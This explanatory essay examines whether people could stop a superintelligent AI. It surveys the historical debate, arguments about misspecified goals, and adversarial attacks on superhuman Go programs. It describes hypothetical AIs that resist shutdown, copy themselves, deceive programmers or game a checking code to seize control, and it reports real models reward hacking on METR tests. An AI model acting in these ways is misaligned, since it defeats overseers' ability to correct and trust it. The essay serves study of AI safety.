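# Could people stop a superintelligent AI? The Godzilla scenario and its critics

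## What the dispute is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether people could stop such a machine once it began to do harm. Some expect that no human measure would work. Others think that a switch, a fixed rule or a power cut would be enough, or that the danger is only science fiction. If people can always shut the system down later, they can build it first and correct mistakes as they appear; otherwise, they have to stop it before it exists.

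No AI system in use in October 2026 is a superintelligence. The leading companies do sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent may write and run programs, search the web or send messages with little supervision. People disagree about how far such systems are from a superintelligence. Employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI can create a superintelligence.

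### Two pictures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known pessimists, wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (quoted in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*). An essay in Nautilus describes a hypothetical AI that improves itself until it is a billion times more intelligent than a human. People would then be "like ants at its feet" and could hope at best for benign neglect.

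The dispute depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. *The Problem*, a statement of the pessimist case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military capacity. Anyone who accepts that definition has already conceded that people would lose a fight. The definition at the head of this section covers only intellectual tasks, so it leaves open how much power a superintelligence would have over the physical world.

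The rival picture is less dramatic and its supporters have written less about it, so one of its clearest statements comes from an opponent. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell reports that perhaps the most common response he hears from fellow AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off." A power switch is the plainest example of a simple safeguard, a measure that works without any understanding of the system's reasoning. Fixed rules and automatic pauses are other examples. These safeguards are appealing because people can use them without having to out-think the machine.

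Russell thinks the switch fails specifically against a superintelligence, because such a system would have foreseen the switch and taken steps against it. It wouldn't need to fear death to do this, since a system pursuing any objective will fail at that objective if someone turns it off. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares. His reply explains why a system would resist being switched off better than it explains how. Russell moves within a sentence from foreseeing the switch to disabling it, but a system could foresee a switch without being able to disable it.

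Other critics reject the scenario's premises before considering whether people could switch the AI off. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, treats the escape of a runaway AI as a persistent trope of science fiction, though it accepts that advanced AI deserves regulation. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who hold that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien preferences and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It objects that the two have offered an extended metaphor with no testable theory underneath. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it also applies to the claim that people could switch off a superintelligence, which nobody has tested.

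### From Turing to Bostrom

The off switch entered the debate when Alan Turing (1951) mentioned it in passing in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio. He asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to losing our place to the pig or the rat, but said the danger from machines was much closer and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. Russell takes the remark as a sign that Turing put little faith in the switch. The talk doesn't settle that, because Turing grants the switch for the sake of argument and then discusses humiliation. He was gloomier in another text of the same year, quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*,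 where he wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could escape its makers' control through speed, without surpassing human intelligence, if it finished its work before they understood what it was doing. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was attacking a popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it. Many concluded from this belief that a machine's makers could interfere whenever they liked. He pointed to the draughts programs of his day, which could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

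In one of Wiener's examples, a driver reacts too late and hits a wall. In another, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A third, from neurology, is a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position. Wiener thought people who run very fast machines are in a similar state: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In all of these cases the brake or switch may work, but people lack the information they need to know when to use it.

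Five years later, in a paper usually dated 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As an article in Gizmodo points out, people who quote the sentence usually drop the condition. The condition matters because it makes Good's method of control depend on the machine's cooperation, so the method is not a simple safeguard.

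In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the darker picture exact by defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The actor might be a state, a company or the AI itself. Others can intervene from outside, by force if necessary, only until some actor gains this advantage. After that, an off switch works only if the dominant actor allows it.

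Whether any project could get that far ahead was disputed from the beginning. Katja Grace (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant suggested that the United States might have held such an advantage with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities would probably not have defeated it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it plunder everyone else. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could confer the advantage,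 especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

### The Godzilla image

The Godzilla image comes from Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, he compares the hope of understanding or controlling a superintelligence to the belief that "a strand of a spider’s web could restrain Godzilla". In the Godzilla scenario, no human measure could stop a superintelligence once it is loose.

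Following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Hunt argues that people cannot understand how present AI works or predict what it will do, and that this can only get worse as the systems improve. Any method of control will therefore have some chance of failure. He also thinks AI will probably go from human level to superintelligence "essentially overnight", and that a superintelligence will find and exploit any flaw, however small. He concludes that imperfect methods are worthless and that the only option is to pause the development of the largest models now, across the world.

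The dispute is mainly about whether superintelligence would arrive overnight. Hunt put his case to Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time. Leike answered that no solution in the real world is perfect, that some are good enough and others are not, and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. If systems improve gradually, people can find and fix the flaws in a weak system before a stronger one arrives. When Hunt asked what would happen if a sudden jump came before there were any strong solutions, Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer. The two men disagreed more about how much to rely on the assumption of a sudden jump than about what one would do.

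The premises also don't establish how likely people are to be able to control such an AI. Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, guessed that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt guessed that it might raise the chance from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Their guesses differ by a factor of ten billion, although they accept much the same argument, and neither offers a calculation.

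As a comparison, Godzilla has a weakness that matters here. The creature in the films owes nothing to the electricity grid. An AI system runs on computers that somebody owns, houses and pays to power, and a person who cuts the supply is not trying to overpower it in the way a strand of web would have to overpower a monster. The image recovers its force only if the system can run somewhere else as well, or can get at the people who hold the switch. A sceptic could just as easily turn the monster against the pessimists, as proof that their fear comes from films. (The phrase "Godzilla strategies", which circulates among AI safety researchers, means something else, namely plans that use one AI to restrain another.)

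Hunt's remedy is to halt the development of advanced AI, which he believes people can still do if they act early. Both camps therefore accept that people have some power to stop AI, but they disagree about how long that power lasts.

### Four questions, and four conditions

People on both sides tend to conflate four questions: whether a superintelligence would make errors that people could exploit, whether it would try to prevent people from stopping it, whether it could succeed if it tried, and whether people would act in time. The critics whom Russell quotes address different questions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds one in, which bears on whether a superintelligence would try to prevent a stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a claim about people when he trusts the "culture of safety in advanced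 societies". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, addresses the question of errors. He denies that a program could be clever enough to subvert society for the sake of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. A related objection is that the scenario contradicts itself by making one machine both unbeatable and obtuse.

Any one of these men could be right without the others being right. A system might misunderstand what people want but make no mistakes about locks, passwords and guards, so its harmful errors would not necessarily make it easier to stop. A system might also resist being stopped and fail. Even without resistance, the outcome could be disastrous if the people in charge were as slow as Wiener's bottle manufacturer. That would be a failure to stop the machine, but not evidence for the Godzilla scenario, in which people try to stop it and lose.

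To stop a dangerous system, people must notice the danger, decide to act, have a mechanism that works, and leave nothing running elsewhere. All four conditions have to hold at once. With a burst pipe, for example, somebody has to see the water coming through the ceiling and decide to shut off the supply, even though the neighbours on the same main will complain. The stopcock has to turn, and after twenty years under the sink it may have seized. There must also be no full tank in the loft that keeps draining into the bedroom after the main is closed. Critics who say that people would simply notice and pull the plug are assuming all four conditions but mention only the first and third.

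Water can flood a house without any intelligence, but a very capable system could make each condition for stopping it harder to meet. It could hide what it does, win over the people who would have to decide, tamper with the shutdown mechanism or copy itself to other computers. Whether a given system could do any of these things is a factual question, and it might be able to do some but not others.

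The second condition raises a difficulty even for people who find a rogue machine far-fetched. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence lies in the power it would confer and in the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not people lose control of the system. Although Hunt writes about Godzilla, he too expects the nearer risk to come from people who use such systems maliciously. In that case, the switch may work, but the people able to use it may not want to.

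## An AI that misreads its goal: smiling faces and the dopamine drip

The complaint that the Godzilla scenario depicts a machine as both unbeatable and stupid is at least twenty years old. In June 2006, Yudkowsky argued by email with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, about an imaginary AI that fills the galaxy with smiling faces. Hibbard thought that any machine intelligent enough to do this would be too intelligent to want to. If he was right, only a machine with serious gaps in its understanding could cause such a disaster, and people would have a good chance of stopping it.

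### Tiny smiling faces

The argument began with Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in *Magical Categories*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotional values, so that the later machines would be rewarded whenever people were happy. The proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

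In a draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a network trained on pictures of smiling people came across a tiny picture of a smiley. If the network counted it as a smile, a superintelligence that took its values from the network might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He wrote that the story assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He added that face recognition systems could already pick out particular people in surveillance video.

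Yudkowsky (2006) replied on a mailing list that telling smileys from human smiles is trivial, because a computer can distinguish any two different pictures by comparing their pixels. But he doubted that the AI would class human smiles as good and smileys as bad, as Hibbard hoped. A botanist and a cook can both tell a tomato from a carrot, but they may disagree about whether a tomato is a vegetable because they sort plants for different purposes, and better eyesight wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

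Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from three pictures of smiles, labeled good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. Later it becomes far more capable and encounters galaxies, microscopic factories and smileys. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all fifteen labels, but so does a rule that also counts smileys, so nobody could tell from the labels which rule the AI had learned.

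He later worked out how many such rules there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule that sorts images into good and bad makes a two-way choice for each one, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each new labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules. After a million examples, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules still fit, and the exponent has barely changed. The system therefore needs a built-in leaning towards certain rules, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. The examples don't guarantee that this leaning matches the one people have.

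Yudkowsky's calculation shows that a strange rule is possible, but not that it is likely. The same calculation applies to the face recognition systems that Hibbard mentioned and to a child learning the word "dog", and both usually sort new cases much as people do.

His example of a strange rule is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance, and the Pentagon could simply send it back. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true, but it illustrates why he thought extra intelligence wouldn't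 help. The network identified the weather correctly, and he expected that even one the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had learned from the same photographs.

New technology also raises cases that people have not yet decided. Yudkowsky notes that labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not tell an AI how to classify a patient on life support, because no Greek labelling them would have had to think about such a patient. This argument is better than the one from counting because it gives a reason to expect that a system's rule and its makers' wishes will differ just when the system's new powers make the difference matter.

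Hibbard's charge concerns only what the AI counts as a smile. Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that makes no such mistake. Even if its idea of a smile matched Hibbard's in every case, it could get more smiles by wiring people's faces into a permanent grin and making copies than by making anyone happy. The AI would be applying the concept correctly, but smiles were never quite what its designers cared about. A goal is misspecified when its written or trained form differs from what its designers meant.

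Either failure could stay hidden while the AI was weak. Until it could manufacture smileys or alter faces, it would have to get its smiles by pleasing people, and its makers would conclude that their method worked. A reader of *Magical Categories* thought the AI might start deceiving its programmers before it gained those powers. If it foresaw them, it would gain far more by tricking its programmers than by earning a few smiles honestly, so it might hold back anything that would disturb them. People would then miss the danger, which they must notice before they can stop it.

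By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended the design that Yudkowsky had attacked. In 2004 he had proposed letting people's expressions of agreement shape the machine's idea of happiness, instead of leaving it fixed. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then fill the world with tiny loudspeakers chirping approval. Hibbard also asked him to consider a stronger design, which would average happiness over many people and give the dead the lowest possible score, so that the machine would have no motive to kill unhappy people. This request somewhat weakens Hibbard's own charge, because he wouldn't need a rule against killing unhappy people if he could trust an intelligent machine to see that killing them is no way to make people happy.

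His account of reinforcement learning poses a similar problem for his argument. He described it as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, the means can improve without the motives improving.

### The dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, extended Hibbard's charge to a family of scenarios. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), comes from a remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people so that they were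 happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observed that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

Loosemore traced these stories to an assumption about how the machine works. In his view, the AI they describe stores its knowledge as explicit statements, breaks its goal into smaller goals, and chooses whatever it expects to score highest. It also never second-guesses a conclusion once it has reached it, an assumption Loosemore named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

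To illustrate the doctrine, he imagines the programmers reminding the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error can make it act against their intentions, and that the drip plan is a perfect example of such an error. The scenario only works, he says, if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Yet a superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited resources force it to cut some searches short. If it knew it was fallible in these ways and still treated its conclusions as beyond question, it would have a contradiction at the centre of its thinking.

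Loosemore cites a passage by Muehlhauser and a co-author as evidence that his opponents hold the doctrine. The passage describes a "Golem Genie" that is enormously powerful and completely literal, and that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. This doesn't quite support him, because a literal genie could revise its opinions about everything in the world, including the best way to follow its rules, and still follow those rules exactly.

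Loosemore also used the doctrine to dismiss a wider set of warnings. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had predicted that, without special precautions, an AI with almost any goal would resist being turned off and try to copy itself to other machines. Loosemore held that only a system convinced of its own infallibility could be so single-minded. But Russell's reason for expecting resistance applies just as well to a machine that doubts its own conclusions.

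Pinker, who also doubts that intelligence is a general power over the world, made much the same charge in *Enlightenment Now*. He found it absurd that an AI so brilliant would wreak havoc through "elementary blunders" of misunderstanding. The philosopher Phil Torres complains in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that the chapter spends a great deal of energy on straw men. Whether Pinker is attacking a straw man here depends on who is supposed to have blundered, the machine or the people who set its goal.

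### Knowing and caring

Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker put the charge in different ways, but its general form is this:

1. An AI that nobody can stop must be extremely good at understanding the world, including people.
2. An AI that understands people so well knows what its makers meant by the goal they gave it.
3. An AI that knows what its makers meant will act accordingly.
4. The AI in these scenarios acts against what its makers meant.

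It follows that the AI does not know what its makers meant. But then it doesn't understand people well enough to be unstoppable, so the scenario fails.

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant but denies that it would act accordingly, so he rejects premise 3. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, he complains that even competent programmers slip into imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that already has sensible preferences, reads its code as instructions and corrects the programmer's mistakes. He had made the point earlier in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) with a story about a programming student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, so the answer was always zero. The student thought the computer should put the lines in the right order because the right solution was logical, but his program contained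 nothing that could work out what he wanted.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered Loosemore along the same lines in 2013. He compared the AI to a genie that understands a wish better than the person making it, but grants something else because it doesn't care what the person meant. Accurately understanding human values would help such an AI predict people, but wouldn't make those values its goals. Yudkowsky summarized the argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted."

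People often understand a purpose without being motivated by it. Many know that a taste for sugar evolved because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but they still eat sweets. A tax lawyer may understand the intent of a law better than most of the legislators who voted for it, and use that understanding to find loopholes.

Bensinger argues that engineers can't simply give the AI the goal of doing what they mean and let it use its intelligence to work out what that is. They have to build this goal into an early machine, long before it is clever enough to understand what they mean, so they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to do it. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the superintelligence that develops from that machine will understand their mistake perfectly but have no reason to fix it.

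Loosemore denied that any of this applied to his argument. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, he insists that he assumes only that the AI is consistent, not that it shares human values. The AI in the scenario is inconsistent, he argues, because it knows that it can make errors and has overwhelming evidence that the drip plan is one, yet it carries on. In effect, he replaces premise 3 with the claim that an intelligent system will correct an error once it knows about it.

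The difficulty is that "error" can mean two things here. If the machine expects the drip to raise everyone's dopamine and it won't, the machine has made an error by its own standards and has a reason to change the plan. If its designers wrote "dopamine" when they meant happiness, the error is theirs, and the machine can know all about it without holding contradictory beliefs. One of Loosemore's readers imagined a machine that maximises a quantity called B001 and discovers that its programmers would have preferred B002. The reader asked why the machine would change itself to maximise B002. Loosemore replied that this was just the standard line his essay had already demolished, though it is hard to see where the essay does so.

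The charge of self-contradiction therefore fails only against the version of the scenario in which the AI understands its makers. Loosemore is right about stories in which the AI misreads its instructions and takes "make people happy" to mean the drip because it has no grasp of happiness. He asks why such a machine would misunderstand this instruction yet handle every other subtlety brilliantly, including those involved in outwitting people who want to switch it off. A machine with such a large gap in its understanding would probably misunderstand other things too, and people might be able to exploit that. Go players have found that even superhuman systems make errors of skill. A misspecified goal is not an error of skill, so it gives people no such weakness to exploit.

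### The checking code

Loosemore also proposed a remedy in which part of the AI's program, which he called the checking code, would compare the AI's plans with what its programmers said they intended. If the programmers objected to a plan, the AI would drop it. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and called it extremely good, but he then found a flaw. An AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might do better by rewiring their brains than by changing its code.

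Loosemore found a gap in this reply. An AI that has to ask before it acts would also have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. The scenario works only if the AI ranks efficiency above the duty to ask, and engineers don't have to build it that way.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have had different mechanisms in mind. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI tries to maximise the programmers' approval, so it gains by manufacturing that approval. In Loosemore's, the programmers have to approve every plan before the AI carries it out. Loosemore's design is better, and it rules out the brain-rewiring story as Yudkowsky told it. But an AI that asked about every small step would be useless, so its makers still have to decide which steps need permission. They also need it to describe its plans without misleading them.

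One reader imagined how an AI could obey its checking code, which requires it to ask its programmers before acting, and still defeat the code's purpose. The AI wants to make smileys and knows that its programmers would refuse, so it asks them only for permission to build microscopic machines, which it says will increase happiness. They agree, and it uses the machines to take control of the programmers.

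A check of this sort runs inside the AI and depends on what the AI tells its programmers, so it has the same weakness as Good's docile machine. Loosemore wanted something close to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Corrigibility would make a machine with a bad goal much less dangerous, because its makers could change the goal. Loosemore treats the checking code as a trivial matter of putting the directives in the right order, but his opponents think the code is as hard to specify as the goal itself.

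Loosemore also argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence that its dopamine drip plan is an error has probably ignored such evidence before. If "it spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", he argues, it could never have become superintelligent.

This is a good argument about beliefs. A system that keeps false conclusions about physics or people will fail at its tasks, and its makers will repair it or give up on it. The argument is much weaker for goals. An AI whose goal is smiles has as much reason to learn physics as one whose goal is human happiness, and while both are weak they will behave in much the same way. Developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, as Loosemore says, but a check catches a bad goal only if the goal affects something the developers are checking.

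Loosemore also predicted that a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as what he calls a swarm relaxation system. In such a system, large numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single statement of a goal decides everything. He says human minds work this way, so about seven billion examples of the design exist, while there are none of the logical machine his opponents describe. But if the AI's goal and beliefs don't contradict each other, it has nothing to repair. Human minds are also weak evidence that the design is safe, since people often understand one another's wishes and ignore them.

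### Language models as a test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can discuss what people mean by happiness, which no machine could do when Hibbard and Loosemore wrote. They are neural networks and do not reason from a list of explicit statements, so they resemble Loosemore's preferred design more than the logical machine he criticized. A current model usually understands an ordinary request, including much that the user leaves unsaid, and it can explain what would be wrong with putting everyone on a dopamine drip.

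This counts heavily against the crude story in which a powerful AI fails to grasp what people mean, but it is less clear whether it counts against Yudkowsky. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that it should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits pretty well. Barnett made clear that he was not accusing the institute of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values.

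His claim was about specifying those values, which means producing something people can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome would be. Barnett agrees that an AI's private understanding isn't enough, because the AI might lie or stay silent. But if a model answers questions about outcomes openly, and nearly as well as a thoughtful person, people have much of what earlier writers thought would be so hard to get.

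Language models already understand a good deal about human wishes, before anyone has built a superintelligence and while developers are still shaping the models' behaviour. This weakens Bensinger's argument from timing, since he expected engineers to set the AI's goals before it could understand them. Developers also use this understanding to shape the models. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises its own answers in the light of written principles, and its developers use the results for further training. The method loosely resembles Loosemore's checking code, but it shapes the model in advance and does not vet each plan.

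Barnett's critics were not persuaded. One recalled predicting, in about 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any others, so he learned little from their success. Another reader pointed out that Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007. By 2021, after the release of GPT-3, the critic might already have changed his mind without noticing.

Other critics said the hard part had always been getting an AI to share human values, since it would learn to understand them well anyway. They argued that experience corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct preferences in the same way. Some also expected that a specification good enough for GPT-4 would fail in a far more powerful system, which would search much harder for high-scoring outcomes and find ones that nobody wants.

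Barnett has the stronger argument about the past, because a usable approximation to human judgement has turned out to be easier to obtain than many people expected in 2007. His critics' prediction about far more powerful systems is hard to test until such a system exists. The distinction between beliefs and preferences is easier to examine, because developers often give a model a task in which it can score well without doing what they want.

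A system that takes that opportunity is said to be reward hacking, which means it scores well on the measure of a task without achieving what the task was for. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that times the program. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some leading models cheated on its tasks even though they could say that this was not what the user wanted. In June 2026 it described cheating by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

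If these models had misunderstood their tasks, a better grasp of language should fix the problem, as Hibbard would have expected. But a model that can state what the user wants and still acts against it is a small but real counterexample to premise 3. This evidence is limited because a model's answer to a question about its conduct may not show what guided it during the task. It might recognise cheating when asked, yet have given it no weight while working. Even that would count against Loosemore's view, since he expected a system this sensitive to context to use its knowledge when planning.

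The cheating also differs from the smiley scenario in that the models METR tested were gaming particular tests, and the testers found out. This behaviour doesn't imply that a model could take over a galaxy, or even prevent its operators from ending the test. The worry is that a good understanding of people would help later systems cheat less conspicuously, because a model that can tell which shortcuts its users would object to has some of the knowledge it would need to hide them.

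## A superhuman Go program that loses to a simple trick

Russell compared switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. Three years later he co-authored *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes beating an even stronger Go program in more or less that way. The paper's attacking program wins over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The attacker is a poor player that beginners can beat.

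In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

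An adversarial attack is an input or strategy chosen to make a trained system fail where it normally succeeds. One example is a road sign altered so that a driverless car misreads it. In Go, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### Practice against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against copies of KataGo that didn't change in response to the games. The attacker had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could predict KataGo's replies by submitting any position to the network and getting back the moves. It began with random play and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers started it on early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search. The training took about a million games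 and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacker beat KataGo by getting it to pass while it was behind on points under the computer scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker could then pass and win. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because it made KataGo move even in positions where either player would lose stones by moving and the right choice is to pass.

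The researchers then repeated the training against KataGo with the rule in place, and the new attacker learned a different strategy. It opens with moves so weak that, in one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The attacker then builds a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker closes in on the ring from outside and captures all of it.

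A person who had played for a few months might see the danger and save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network judges a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring the information would circle, so the network would count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had judged few of them.

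The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from which it had gone on to lose, and it chose a losing move every time.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a beginner's rank. It was at a slight disadvantage because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

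Kellin Pelrine, another co-author and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick himself without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, shows that he won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, the strongest program on the same server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone. Pelrine said the trick was "not completely trivial but it’s not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media, citing the Financial Times.

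Other leading Go programs have the same weakness, and people have used the trick against at least four of them. Some readers thought the result concerned only one program. One raised this objection in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post prompted by the attack, and withdrew it after learning about the other programs. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

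### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Wu started to repair KataGo in December 2022 by adding positions with rings to a tiny share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent. Within months the original attacker could hardly win, and it lost all 400 games against a May 2023 version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits.

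Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. One was an arms race, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was a new program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers estimate that the new program plays at the level of the best humans when it has enough search.

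All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on rings (version of May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Extra training on rings (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

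Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. A human player would find the new rings only subtly different from the old ones and no harder to deal with, but KataGo's training on one kind carried over badly to the next. One attack used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences made the attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they needed. After the arms race, the researchers trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself. An opponent that misjudges the same positions is unlikely to build a ring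 and attack it.

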